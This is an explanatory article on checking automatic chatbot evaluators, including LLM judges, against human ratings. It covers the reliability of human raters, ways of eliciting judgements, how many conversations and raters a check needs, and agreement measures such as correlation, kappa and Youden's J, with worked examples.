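# Checking automatic chatbot evaluators against human ratings, with human-to-human conversation as a control

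## What an automatic chatbot evaluator is and how one is checked

An automatic chatbot evaluator is a program that scores a conversation, or one reply in a conversation, in place of a human rater. It takes a transcript (sometimes a recording) and returns a number or a label, such as 4 out of 5 for relevance or "repetitive". Companies and researchers use the scores to compare chatbots with each other, or one version of a chatbot with the next. The evaluator is now usually a large language model, the same kind of program that writes the chatbot's replies.

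The main reason to automate evaluation is cost. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compares human and automatic evaluation as they stood before language models became the usual evaluators. People follow the whole conversation and score it more accurately, while programs are cheaper and faster and their scores are easier to reproduce. Human raters need instructions, screening and pay, and one person's scores can shift with mood. These problems matter most during development, when a team may want to compare dozens of versions and cannot assemble raters for each.

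The workshop's participants wanted programs to supplement human raters, not replace them. The use of language models as evaluators has since grown quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation, about a quarter of them on dialogue. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as evaluator. In 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human evaluation.

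### Three kinds of evaluator

The oldest kind of automatic evaluator compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply, which is what a person said at that point in the conversation. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that the two replies share. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests a movie for the evening. In the reference reply, the other friend refuses and asks for something active. The chatbot instead accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's BLEU score is 0. Word-overlap scores correlate weakly or not at all with human ratings of dialogue.

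A trained scorer needs no reference reply. It is a model trained in advance to recognise some property of good replies, and its only input is the conversation so far and the new reply. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, combined several models: language models measure how fluent the reply is, a retrieval model measures how well it fits the preceding talk, and another model measures whether it uses a fact that the chatbot had to include. In the movie example, a scorer like this can rate the Turing reply highly for fitting the suggestion, whatever the friend really answered. USR was trained without human ratings, but other trained scorers learn from them directly. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, took ModernBERT, a text-reading network small by current standards, and trained a separate copy for each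 quality on conversations that people had already scored.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions and a scoring scale. It needs no additional training, which explains much of its popularity. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the organisers' full prompt from a research competition, the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge. The prompt gives the model the role of an impartial evaluator and lists ten qualities, each with a one-line question. For relevance, the question is whether all the chatbot's replies are relevant given what came before. The model must ignore the user's side, score each quality from 1 to 5, and return only the scores.

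That judge scores one conversation at a time. Other judges compare two conversations, or two replies, and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which set out the case for using LLMs to judge chatbots, reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

### Scoring a reply, a conversation or a chatbot

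At turn level, the evaluator scores a single reply, and at dialogue level, it scores a whole conversation. At system level, each chatbot's score is the average over many of its conversations or replies, and these averages are usually used to rank the chatbots.

Some qualities only make sense at one of these levels. One can judge a reply's grammar or relevance right away, but judging whether a chatbot recovers from its own mistakes or explores a topic in depth requires the whole conversation. Mehri, Choi and their co-authors therefore list different qualities for turns and for dialogues.

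An evaluator's agreement with human ratings also depends on the level at which it is measured. Mehri and Eskenazi compared USR with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. On the same replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about set topics, the correlation was 0.42 at turn level and 1.0 at system level. The system-level figure was higher because averaging over sixty replies per source cancels much of the error in individual scores, and because there were at most six sources to rank, some with very different human ratings. People gave newly written human replies 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, and the best chatbot setting 2.76. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to choose between two chatbots but still be poor at identifying which replies went wrong.

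### Who is talking to whom

Most evaluators are meant to score conversations between a person and a chatbot, but they are also used on conversations between two people. The CANDOR collection, for example, holds 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers who were instructed to talk for at least 25 minutes and who afterwards answered a long survey about how the conversation went.

Two chatbots can also talk to each other, so with an automatic evaluator neither the chat nor the scoring needs a person. *Spot The Bot* (2020) pairs chatbots this way but uses human judges. Crowdworkers read the chatbot conversations mixed in with conversations between people. The winner is the chatbot they most often take for a human, and the conversations between people mark the upper limit.

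In *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) prompted a language model to play a user with an emotional story. They were testing chatbots that listen to such users, and two of these chatbots talking to each other would not produce a realistic exchange.

However, chatbots can behave somewhat differently with simulated users than with real ones. Svikhnushina and Pu sorted chatbots' replies by type and compared them with replies from earlier chats in which people had played the same scenes. In the first reply, the share of questions was nearly identical, at 53.0% with people and 52.9% with a language model playing the user, but both sets of chats opened with the same message. By the third reply, it was 27.7% with people and 14.3% with the model. The chatbots were the same in both sets, so an evaluator that scores only simulated chats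 is scoring behaviour somewhat different from what people would see.

### The steps of a validation

Any kind of evaluator must be checked against human ratings before it can be trusted. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says testers should make this comparison on a representative sample whenever a program does the scoring. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

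Checking an evaluator begins with defining the quality to be rated, which is easy to get wrong. In the competition that Mendonça and colleagues describe, humans rated "curiosity" by how much the chatbot tried to get to know the user, while the prompt for the LLM judge asked whether the chatbot explored the topic further. For "proactivity", the human definition was about moving the conversation along different topics, and the judge's was about anticipating the user's needs. A low correlation on such a quality may be due to the mismatched definitions as much as to a bad evaluator. To guard against vague definitions, Mehri and Eskenazi ran a pilot round in which six researchers each rated thirty replies, compared and discussed their results, and rewrote the instructions before the real rating began.

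The sample conversations should resemble those that the evaluator will score later. The competition used undergraduates. In its later rounds, the organisers randomly assigned each student a chatbot and a topic, such as finding an apartment or asking for help with late homework, for a chat of about 15 turns. They set aside 185 conversations from 2023 and early 2024 for development and kept 120 from late 2024 for the final test. A team that adjusts a prompt until its scores match one set of ratings needs fresh ratings to find out how good the prompt is. Elizabeth and colleagues, who competed, found that their trained scorers did well on the development data but worse on the test data, although the rating scales had also changed between the two.

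People then rate the sample without seeing the evaluator's scores. A rater who knows the evaluator gave a 4 may lean towards 4, and the agreement would then partly measure that influence. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 replies. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM judge's.

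The human rater can be either the person who had the chat or an outsider who reads it afterwards. Svikhnushina and Pu compare the outsider to someone who rates a restaurant from its reviews without having eaten there. Most automatic evaluators are nevertheless built to reproduce the outsider's score.

The evaluator then scores the same items. In a small validation reported in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 replies from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Two LLM judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each reply three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen for 92.3%.

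Scores this steady can still be wrong, so the validation must also measure their agreement with the human ratings. Tiwari found a Pearson correlation (which compares the scores themselves and not just their order) of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. Both judges also scored too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost 10. An evaluator can rank replies well and still score all of them too high. Both judges are small models, so these results may not hold for the strongest ones.

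An evaluator's agreement with a human rater should be compared with how well human raters agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the automatic judge's agreement with the first expert was 0.52 on kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so the judge agreed with the first expert almost as well as the second expert did. Both scores were modest because the labels were hard for the experts and the judge to apply.

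The way agreement is summarised can also make an evaluator look better than it is. The organisers of the Dialog System Technology Challenge ranked entries by their average absolute Spearman correlation with human ratings over the ten qualities. Their own LLM judge came first with 0.17, partly because this method counted its slightly negative correlations on qualities such as trust and skill in its favour. With the signs kept, its average is 0.12. On overall quality alone, its correlation was 0.38.

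If the agreement is good enough for the purpose, researchers can use the evaluator on conversations that nobody has rated, which is the reason for checking it. The main risk is that these conversations may differ from the ones in the check. The late-2024 test included a Mistral model that had not appeared in the development conversations. Every automatic evaluator scored it favourably relative to the other chatbots, but the human ratings placed it significantly lower. Nobody would have noticed this discrepancy without human ratings of the new conversations. Mendonça and colleagues think it probably accounts for much of the fall in correlation between development and test.

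Many researchers skip the comparison. In Yang and colleagues' review, 254 (37%) of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge reported checking it against human judgements. The reviewers used language models to extract this information from the papers, and human readers agreed with the extraction 89% of the time on a sample of 90 papers.

### Two questions about a score

All the steps above test whether the evaluator agrees with people, and all three kinds of evaluator are judged on this. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) objects that the field has come to treat "quality" as another word for agreement with human preferences, and has left open whether the conversations people rate highly produce good results. For some chatbots, researchers can measure the result directly, for instance by testing students before and after a session with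 a tutoring program. Open-ended conversation rarely has such a test, so human ratings remain the standard.

An evaluator's score may not mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a person. An evaluator could rank chatbots just as people do and still give a chatbot's polished paragraph a point more than an equally good but untidy human answer. Ratings of chatbots alone would not reveal this, so some researchers have the evaluator score people as well. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) first tested LLM judges on the CANDOR conversations between strangers. They then collected 200 voice conversations in which a caller tried to book or change a flight. Each task appears five times, once with a human agent and four times with an AI system, a different one each time.

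## How reliable human ratings of conversations are

The human ratings used to check an automatic evaluator contain errors. Two people often score the same conversation differently, and one person may give it a different score a few weeks later. Anyone checking an evaluator needs to know how large these errors are, because they limit how closely any evaluator can match the ratings.

### One rating and the average of several

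Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues measured this error in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), using 200 conversations in which one person recommended movies to another. Four to eight crowd workers read each conversation, imagined themselves as the person looking for a movie, and answered 18 questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

The analysis treats a rating as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the conversation, the strictness of the rater and a leftover error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the conversations themselves. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.30, depending on the question. Raters were most consistent on satisfaction and the accuracy of the recommendations, and least consistent on how human the recommender seemed, although every recommender was a person.

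Averaging over several raters cancels some of the error. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). With about five raters, a reliability of 0.30 rises to 0.69, and 0.12 rises to 0.41. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by AI models, uses the same formula in reverse to decide how many raters to hire. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 3(1 − r)/r raters. For the movie conversations, that would be about 7 raters for satisfaction (r = 0.30) and 22 for humanness (r = 0.12).

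Müller and colleagues also found a problem that more raters would not fix. Answers to most of the 18 questions rose and fell together, so a reader who liked a conversation tended to rate it highly for trust, accuracy and attentiveness. Psychologists call this a halo effect. An evaluator that correlates well with the ratings for "trust" may therefore be measuring little more than general approval.

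### Disagreement that is not error

Raters can also disagree because they want different things from a conversation. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts rated chatbot replies and was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts disagreed about style, what the user was feeling, and whether the chatbot should offer advice. For example, one expert found a brief reply cold, while another thought it showed proper restraint. Averaging such ratings gives a stable number, but one that depends on who is on the panel. *GrowLoop* therefore requires an evaluator to match the experts only where they agree. Where they disagree, the evaluator's score only has to fall within the range of reasonable opinions.

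Some raters also use a scale very differently from others. For *Useless but Safe?* (2026), people judged whether 421 user messages in test conversations sounded natural, and a majority said yes for 82.1% of them. Yet agreement between raters was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.057), and the share of messages that individual raters called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%. Kappa tends to be low when one label is much more common than the other, because raters would then often agree by chance. That cannot explain such a wide range between individuals, though some of it may be because they rated different messages.

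Raters seem to agree somewhat less on longer material. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI tutors, kappa averaged 0.05 lower for multi-turn conversations than for single exchanges. One likely reason is that raters of a long conversation must also decide when a problem began.

When human raters disagree, there is no clear answer to check an evaluator against. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of raters answered 595 questions about transcripts of AI agents dealing with each other, and agreed on 437 of them (73%). The automatic scorer gave the same answer as the raters on 91% of those 437. The other 158 questions are of little use for judging the scorer's accuracy. Noisy human ratings also limit how strongly automatic scores can correlate with them, and *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found higher correlations between automatic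 and human scores where the human raters agreed more.

### Five ways to ask for a judgement

The way researchers ask for a judgement can change the result. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods with crowd workers:

- The worker chats with one chatbot and marks each reply as it comes.
- The worker chats with one chatbot and rates it from 1 to 5 at the end.
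- The worker sees two possible replies at every turn, one from each of two chatbots, and picks the better one. The chat continues from there.
- The worker reads two finished conversations between a person and a chatbot, and picks the better chatbot.
- The worker does the same with conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself.

All five methods compared BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three others. One was the same chatbot without its minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. Another was a smaller version with 90 million parameters. The last was the same size as BlenderBot3B but was trained only on Reddit posts, without the others' further training on dialogue. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won when workers judged which chatbot they would prefer. For the two methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the win rate is how often a randomly drawn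 rating of BlenderBot3B was higher than a randomly drawn rating of the other chatbot.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, each reply marked | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One chatbot, rated at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Two replies compared at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two conversations with people compared | 77% | 56% | 70% |
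| Two self-chats compared | 82% | 55% | 66% |

The best evaluation method was different for each comparison. Side-by-side methods were much better at separating long replies from short ones, probably because workers could see the difference in length. The Reddit-only model often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this was more obvious to someone choosing between two replies mid-chat than to someone reading a finished conversation. No method separated the large and small models by much, though rating at the end did slightly better. Combining a method that compares replies with one that compares self-chats was a fair compromise, but it gave a win rate of only 69% against the Reddit-only model.

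The researchers expected BlenderBot3B to be the better chatbot in each pair, and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better evaluation method. That is debatable when the chatbots differ in reply length. If workers prefer long replies, a method that makes length more noticeable will increase the effect of that preference on the ratings, whether or not the longer replies are better.

Scores from rating one chatbot at a time depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online, so the team tested all four chatbots over the same period. Replies late in a conversation also appeared to influence the final rating more than early ones.

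These chatbots are outdated, and their win rates don't apply to current systems. The finding about rating methods is more likely to last because it concerns what people notice when they rate. But it comes from only three pairs of chatbots, so it is weak evidence for which method suits a new pair.

### Why rankings can be steadier than ratings

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), Ji, Graham and colleagues tried to make crowd ratings repeatable. Each worker chatted with six chatbots in random order, without knowing which was which, and rated each from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting". Five of the chatbots were genuine, and the sixth was a deliberately bad one that picked replies at random from old conversations and replaced some of the words with words from elsewhere.

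The researchers used the bad chatbot to screen workers. They discarded all of a worker's ratings if the worker did not rate the bad chatbot significantly lower than the genuine ones. This check does not require workers to agree with each other or with a correct answer, and it catches people who give everything a high score. It removed 76 of 249 workers in the first collection run and 109 of 248 in the second.

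The remaining ratings came from both strict and lenient workers. To put them on a common scale, the researchers subtracted each worker's average from their scores and divided the results by that worker's standard deviation (the typical distance of their scores from their average). A 60 from someone who usually gives 40 then becomes a higher score than a 60 from someone who usually gives 70.

The study covered ten chatbots, with more than 100 conversations for each in the first run. The chatbots' average scores in the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969. Pairs of workers who had talked to the same chatbots agreed much less. Among workers who passed the screening, pairwise correlations were most often between 0.6 and 0.7, and many were lower. Some of this disagreement was legitimate, since each worker had a separate conversation and chose its topic.

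An example shows how both results can hold. If a rater is typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and raters' errors are independent, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by only 2 points. With 100 ratings each, two chatbots whose true averages are 10 points apart will nearly always be ranked correctly. But if two single conversations truly differ by 10 points and each has one rating, the ratings will put them in the wrong order more than a third of the time. A dataset can therefore be good enough to check whether an evaluator ranks chatbots correctly, but too noisy to check whether it finds the bad conversations.

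Despite the correlation of 0.969, the ratings may not reliably separate chatbots of similar quality. Ji and colleagues tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% threshold, and the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of the pairs. The ten chatbots varied widely in quality, and some used designs that were already old in 2022. A wide spread in quality makes a high correlation more likely, so the same procedure might rank today's leading chatbots less consistently.

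### Counting behaviours

Asking narrower questions can also reduce disagreement. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had crowd workers mark whether each chatbot reply in a conversation showed certain behaviours. The 16 behaviours included self-contradiction, ignoring the user, stating a false fact and showing empathy. A chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. Workers first practised on three conversations with known answers, and those who made too many mistakes on the last one could not take part.

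The researchers compared this method with three others on the same 400 conversations between students and four chatbots: rating each reply from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and choosing between two conversations. A second worker repeated the judgements on 100 of the conversations. The two workers agreed more on most behaviours than on the ratings or choices, though part of that gain may come from the training.

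Counting was also often better at telling chatbots apart. With 32 conversations for each of four chatbots, counts of self-contradiction differed significantly in five of the six pairs of chatbots, while whole-conversation ratings of consistency differed significantly in two. For relevance, counting did no better than ratings. Together, the counts also best explained how highly the students had rated their own conversations.

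Marking all the behaviours in the final selection took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with about 3 minutes for one set of whole-conversation ratings. Finch and colleagues recommend whole-conversation ratings for measuring overall quality, and counting behaviours for identifying particular strengths and weaknesses.

The error rates are out of date because the team chose its chatbots in October 2021. Between 15% and 20% of those chatbots' replies violated common sense. Counting works best for behaviours that occur fairly often, and insulting and incomprehensible replies were already so rare that the study could not measure agreement on them precisely. Researchers who apply the method to current chatbots may need a new list of behaviours or many more conversations.

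### Developers, crowd workers and students

The same team later used the 400 conversations to test whether it matters who does the rating. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) compared four groups: the 46 students who had talked to the chatbots, 8 students who only read the conversations, 32 crowd workers and 3 chatbot developers. Agreement on single conversations was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between two groups rarely above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

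Comparisons between chatbots were more consistent across groups. When the groups rated conversations from 1 to 5, all but the developers found differences of similar size between the chatbots. The groups disagreed more when they chose between two conversations side by side, although this method gave Smith and colleagues some of their clearest results.

The developers saw larger differences between chatbots than any other group did. For grammar, the average gap between two chatbots was 1.10 standard deviations in the developers' ratings and between 0.43 and 0.58 in the other groups' ratings. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict what ordinary users will think. However, there were only three developers, and they rated fewer than half of the conversations, so the result may reflect those individuals more than developers in general.

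Two groups of raters can also agree on a ranking when one gives lower scores. As Ji and colleagues recount, Amazon employees and ordinary users both rated the chatbots in the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.93, but the employees' were 20% lower on average. A pass mark of 3.5 out of 5 would therefore be harder to reach with employees than with ordinary users.

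### The person who chatted and the outside reader

Svikhnushina and Pu trust participants' ratings more than outsiders' and argue that they also better predict how a chatbot will do in real use. Participants know what they wanted and how they felt, which a transcript may not show. *Substance over Style* (2025) tested how much of this outsiders can infer. Users of coaching chatbots answered 19 questions about their own conversations, and three experts and a language model then answered the same questions from the transcripts. Agreement was low to moderate, highest on fairly objective matters such as goal setting and lower on the user's preferences. The experts' answers were closer to the users' than the model's were.

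The study of rater groups allows a more direct comparison because some of its students chatted with the chatbots, while others from the same university only read the conversations. On overall quality, these two groups agreed at an alpha of 0.28. The student readers and the crowd workers, who also only read the conversations, agreed at 0.27, so taking part made no visible difference beyond the ordinary disagreement between raters. For questions about the text itself, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself, Finch and colleagues recommend raters who did not take part, because they have no experience of the chat that could influence their judgement.

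In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, other people rated the recorded conversations of participants who had dropped out. After adjustment for translation quality and other factors, their average score differed by only 0.009 points from that of participants who rated their own conversations. Similar averages do not show that an outsider would give a particular conversation the same score as its participant, because the two groups could disagree about every conversation and still have the same average.

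Participants' ratings of their own conversations also contain error. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, one participant tried to reproduce their answers about a conversation from weeks before. They matched about 80% of the yes-or-no answers and 60% of the choices between two options. One person and one conversation are too few for a general estimate of how consistent participants' ratings are.

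### More conversations or more raters

A team that can afford 500 ratings could collect one for each of 500 conversations, or five for each of 100. The right choice depends on what the ratings are for.

An estimate of a chatbot's average quality from 500 ratings is likely to be more accurate if 500 conversations are rated once each than if 100 are rated five times each. Raters' errors average out equally in both cases, but the larger sample of conversations is less likely to be unusually good or bad. If conversations typically differ from the chatbot's average by 10 points and raters are typically off by 20, the estimate is off by about 1.0 point with 500 conversations and 1.3 with 100. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation, where rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two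 ratings on half as many documents.

One rating per conversation is a poor standard for checking an evaluator's scores for individual conversations. In the same example, a single rating is typically off by 20 points, and the average of five ratings is typically off by about 9.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this trade-off by simulation. They generated artificial human ratings with the same spread as those in seven real datasets, then created two artificial models to predict them. The better model drew its scores from the same distribution as the human ratings. The worse one did too, but with each item's average shifted up or down by a random amount. The simulation shows how many ratings a test needs to reliably identify the better model, which is much the same problem as choosing between two automatic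 evaluators.

The best arrangement depended on how the researchers measured success. Extra raters helped a great deal when the researchers measured the average distance between a model's score and the human average on each item, because any noise in the human average affects that distance. Extra raters helped less when the researchers counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, because small errors seldom change which model is closer.

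One of the seven datasets consists of conversations between users and two chatbots, rated for abuse. When shifts could be as large as 0.2, the distance measure needed 2,000 human ratings, best arranged as 40 conversations with 50 raters each. Counting wins needed 4,000, best arranged as 400 conversations with 10 raters each. When shifts were no larger than 0.05, the distance measure needed 40,000 ratings and counting wins needed 100,000, both with 100 raters per conversation. The simulated models' scores varied as much as the human raters' scores. But an LLM judge often repeats its scores almost exactly, so comparing two real judges may take fewer ratings. For labels such as "safe" or "unsafe", *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could capture the spread of human opinion if each item had more than ten ratings.

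These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. But one person usually rates many conversations, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They resampled the ratings both with new raters for each conversation and with the same raters throughout, and again compared a good model with a slightly worse one. With the distance measure, keeping the same raters raised the number of ratings needed from 1,000 to 2,500. With a measure based on the most common label, the number rose from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the most they tried.

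A few people who each rate hundreds of conversations provide less information than one would expect from the number of ratings. Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, and many do not record which rater gave which score, so later users cannot correct for strict or lenient raters.

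## Measures of agreement between evaluator and raters

Researchers commonly use several measures of how well an evaluator's scores match human ratings on a validation set. These measure different things, so the same evaluator can look excellent by one and poor by another. Correlation suits scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, while percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and error rates suit labels, such as "faulty" or "sound".

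### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is the evaluator's score for a conversation, y is the human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all conversations, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A conversation raises the sum in the numerator when the evaluator and the raters both score it above their respective averages, or both below. It lowers the sum when one scores it above average and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between -1 and 1.

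Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. If there are no ties among n conversations, and d is the difference between a conversation's two ranks, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman correlation is 1 whenever the evaluator and the raters rank the conversations in the same order, even if the relationship between their scores is not linear.

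Neither measure detects scores that are consistently too high. Suppose people rate four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an evaluator gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both correlations are 1, although every score is one point too high. An evaluator that gave 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 would also have a perfect correlation. This does not matter if researchers only use the scores to rank conversations. But the first evaluator would pass a conversation that people rated 3 if the pass mark were 4. Researchers who use the scores themselves should therefore also report the average difference from the human ratings, as Tiwari did.

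Correlation also depends on the material being rated. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) cites a test of programs that score summaries. The programs' Spearman correlation with human ratings was between 0.45 and 0.59 on news, and between -0.03 and 0.11 on biomedical texts.

### Why correlations differ between levels

Researchers can calculate a correlation from single replies, whole conversations or chatbot averages, and the results can be far apart. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 correlation measures. They combined three coefficients (Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of items the two sets of scores put in the same order) with four ways of grouping the scores:

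- Pool the outputs of all systems and calculate one correlation.
- Average each system's scores, then correlate the averages.
- Calculate a correlation across the outputs of each system, then average over the systems.
- Calculate a correlation across the systems' outputs for each input, then average over the inputs.

Thirty-two automatic evaluators scored six collections of human-rated text, including the dialogue replies from Mehri and Eskenazi's USR study. For judges based on GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, average scores for each system correlated with the human averages at 0.91 to 0.93. Among the outputs of a single system, the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.39.

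One reason for the gap, as with USR, is that averaging cancels random errors. A bias towards one chatbot's style remains, because it shifts all of that chatbot's scores in the same direction.

The other reason is that quality often varies more between chatbots than among one chatbot's conversations. Suppose people rate half of chatbot A's conversations 4 and half 5, and half of chatbot B's 1 and half 2. An evaluator that gives all of A's conversations a 4 and all of B's a 2 has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the pooled ratings, but its scores don't distinguish the better conversations of either chatbot from the worse ones. A high pooled correlation may therefore show only that the validation set included one good chatbot and one bad one.

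System-level correlations are not always higher than those for single texts. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared three older evaluators with human ratings of short texts written by nine systems. For single texts, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 and were all statistically significant. For the nine system averages, only one correlation was significant. Nine systems give few data points, and most chatbot studies compare even fewer.

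A conversation's score may also be an average, taken over the scores of its replies. But a good correlation with human ratings on single replies is no evidence that an evaluator detects faults that span several replies, such as a contradiction between the second and the tenth.

Gao and colleagues recommend pooled Pearson correlation because it gave the most stable results. They repeatedly split the inputs in half, ranked the evaluators on each half, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. The average tau was 0.77 for pooled Pearson and 0.49 for Spearman correlation between system averages. However, a stable measure can still be wrong for the purpose, as the example with two chatbots shows. A team that wants to choose between chatbots needs the correlation between chatbot averages, and one that wants to find bad conversations needs the correlation within each chatbot.

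The correlation within a system also depends on how finely the outputs are scored. When GPT-4-Turbo scored each output once from 1 to 5, the average correlation was 0.31. Averaging ten scores per output raised it to 0.36 but left the correlation between system averages at 0.92.

### Agreement on labels

To see how measures of agreement on labels differ, suppose people read 100 conversations and label 20 of them faulty. An evaluator flags 15 of these 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80.

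Percent agreement is the share of conversations that the evaluator and the raters label the same way. They agree on 15 faulty conversations and 72 sound ones out of 100, or 87%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an evaluator that never flagged anything would reach 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

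People label 20% of the conversations faulty and the evaluator flags 23%. If their judgments were unrelated, both would call a conversation faulty 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the time, and both would call it sound 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 66.2%. Observed agreement is 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have a kappa of 0.

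Kappa treats the evaluator and the people as two equal raters, so it does not distinguish missed faults from false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity do, by taking the human labels as correct. Sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations that the evaluator flags, here 15/20 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged, here 72/80 = 0.90. Youden's J combines them:

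J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the example, J is 0.65. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 has the same J, so the single number again does not separate sensitivity from specificity.

All of these figures are imprecise when they come from only 100 conversations. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, advises researchers to publish confidence intervals and analyse where raters disagree.

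### When faults are rare

The measures change in different ways as faults become rarer. In the table, the evaluator's sensitivity stays at 0.75 and its specificity at 0.90, and only the share of faulty conversations changes.

| Faulty conversations | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's J | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 5% | 89% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.65 | 7% |

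With 5% faulty, chance agreement rises to 83%, which leaves the evaluator little room to do better than chance, and kappa falls to 0.36. The evaluator makes errors at the same rates as before, but the lower kappa might make it seem much worse. A fixed pass mark, such as a kappa of 0.6, therefore makes little sense for serious harms, which are usually rare. Researchers also cannot expect an evaluator tested on a set with many harmful conversations to have the same kappa in ordinary use.

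The fall in kappa reflects a real problem that J does not measure. When 1% of conversations are faulty, 93% of the flags are false alarms. This matters a great deal to a team that reads every flagged conversation, but much less to one that only wants to know which of two chatbots causes harm more often.

Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings of the summaries' form were identical for 78.6% of the items and never more than one point apart. Weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less than large ones, was still -0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell into one category.

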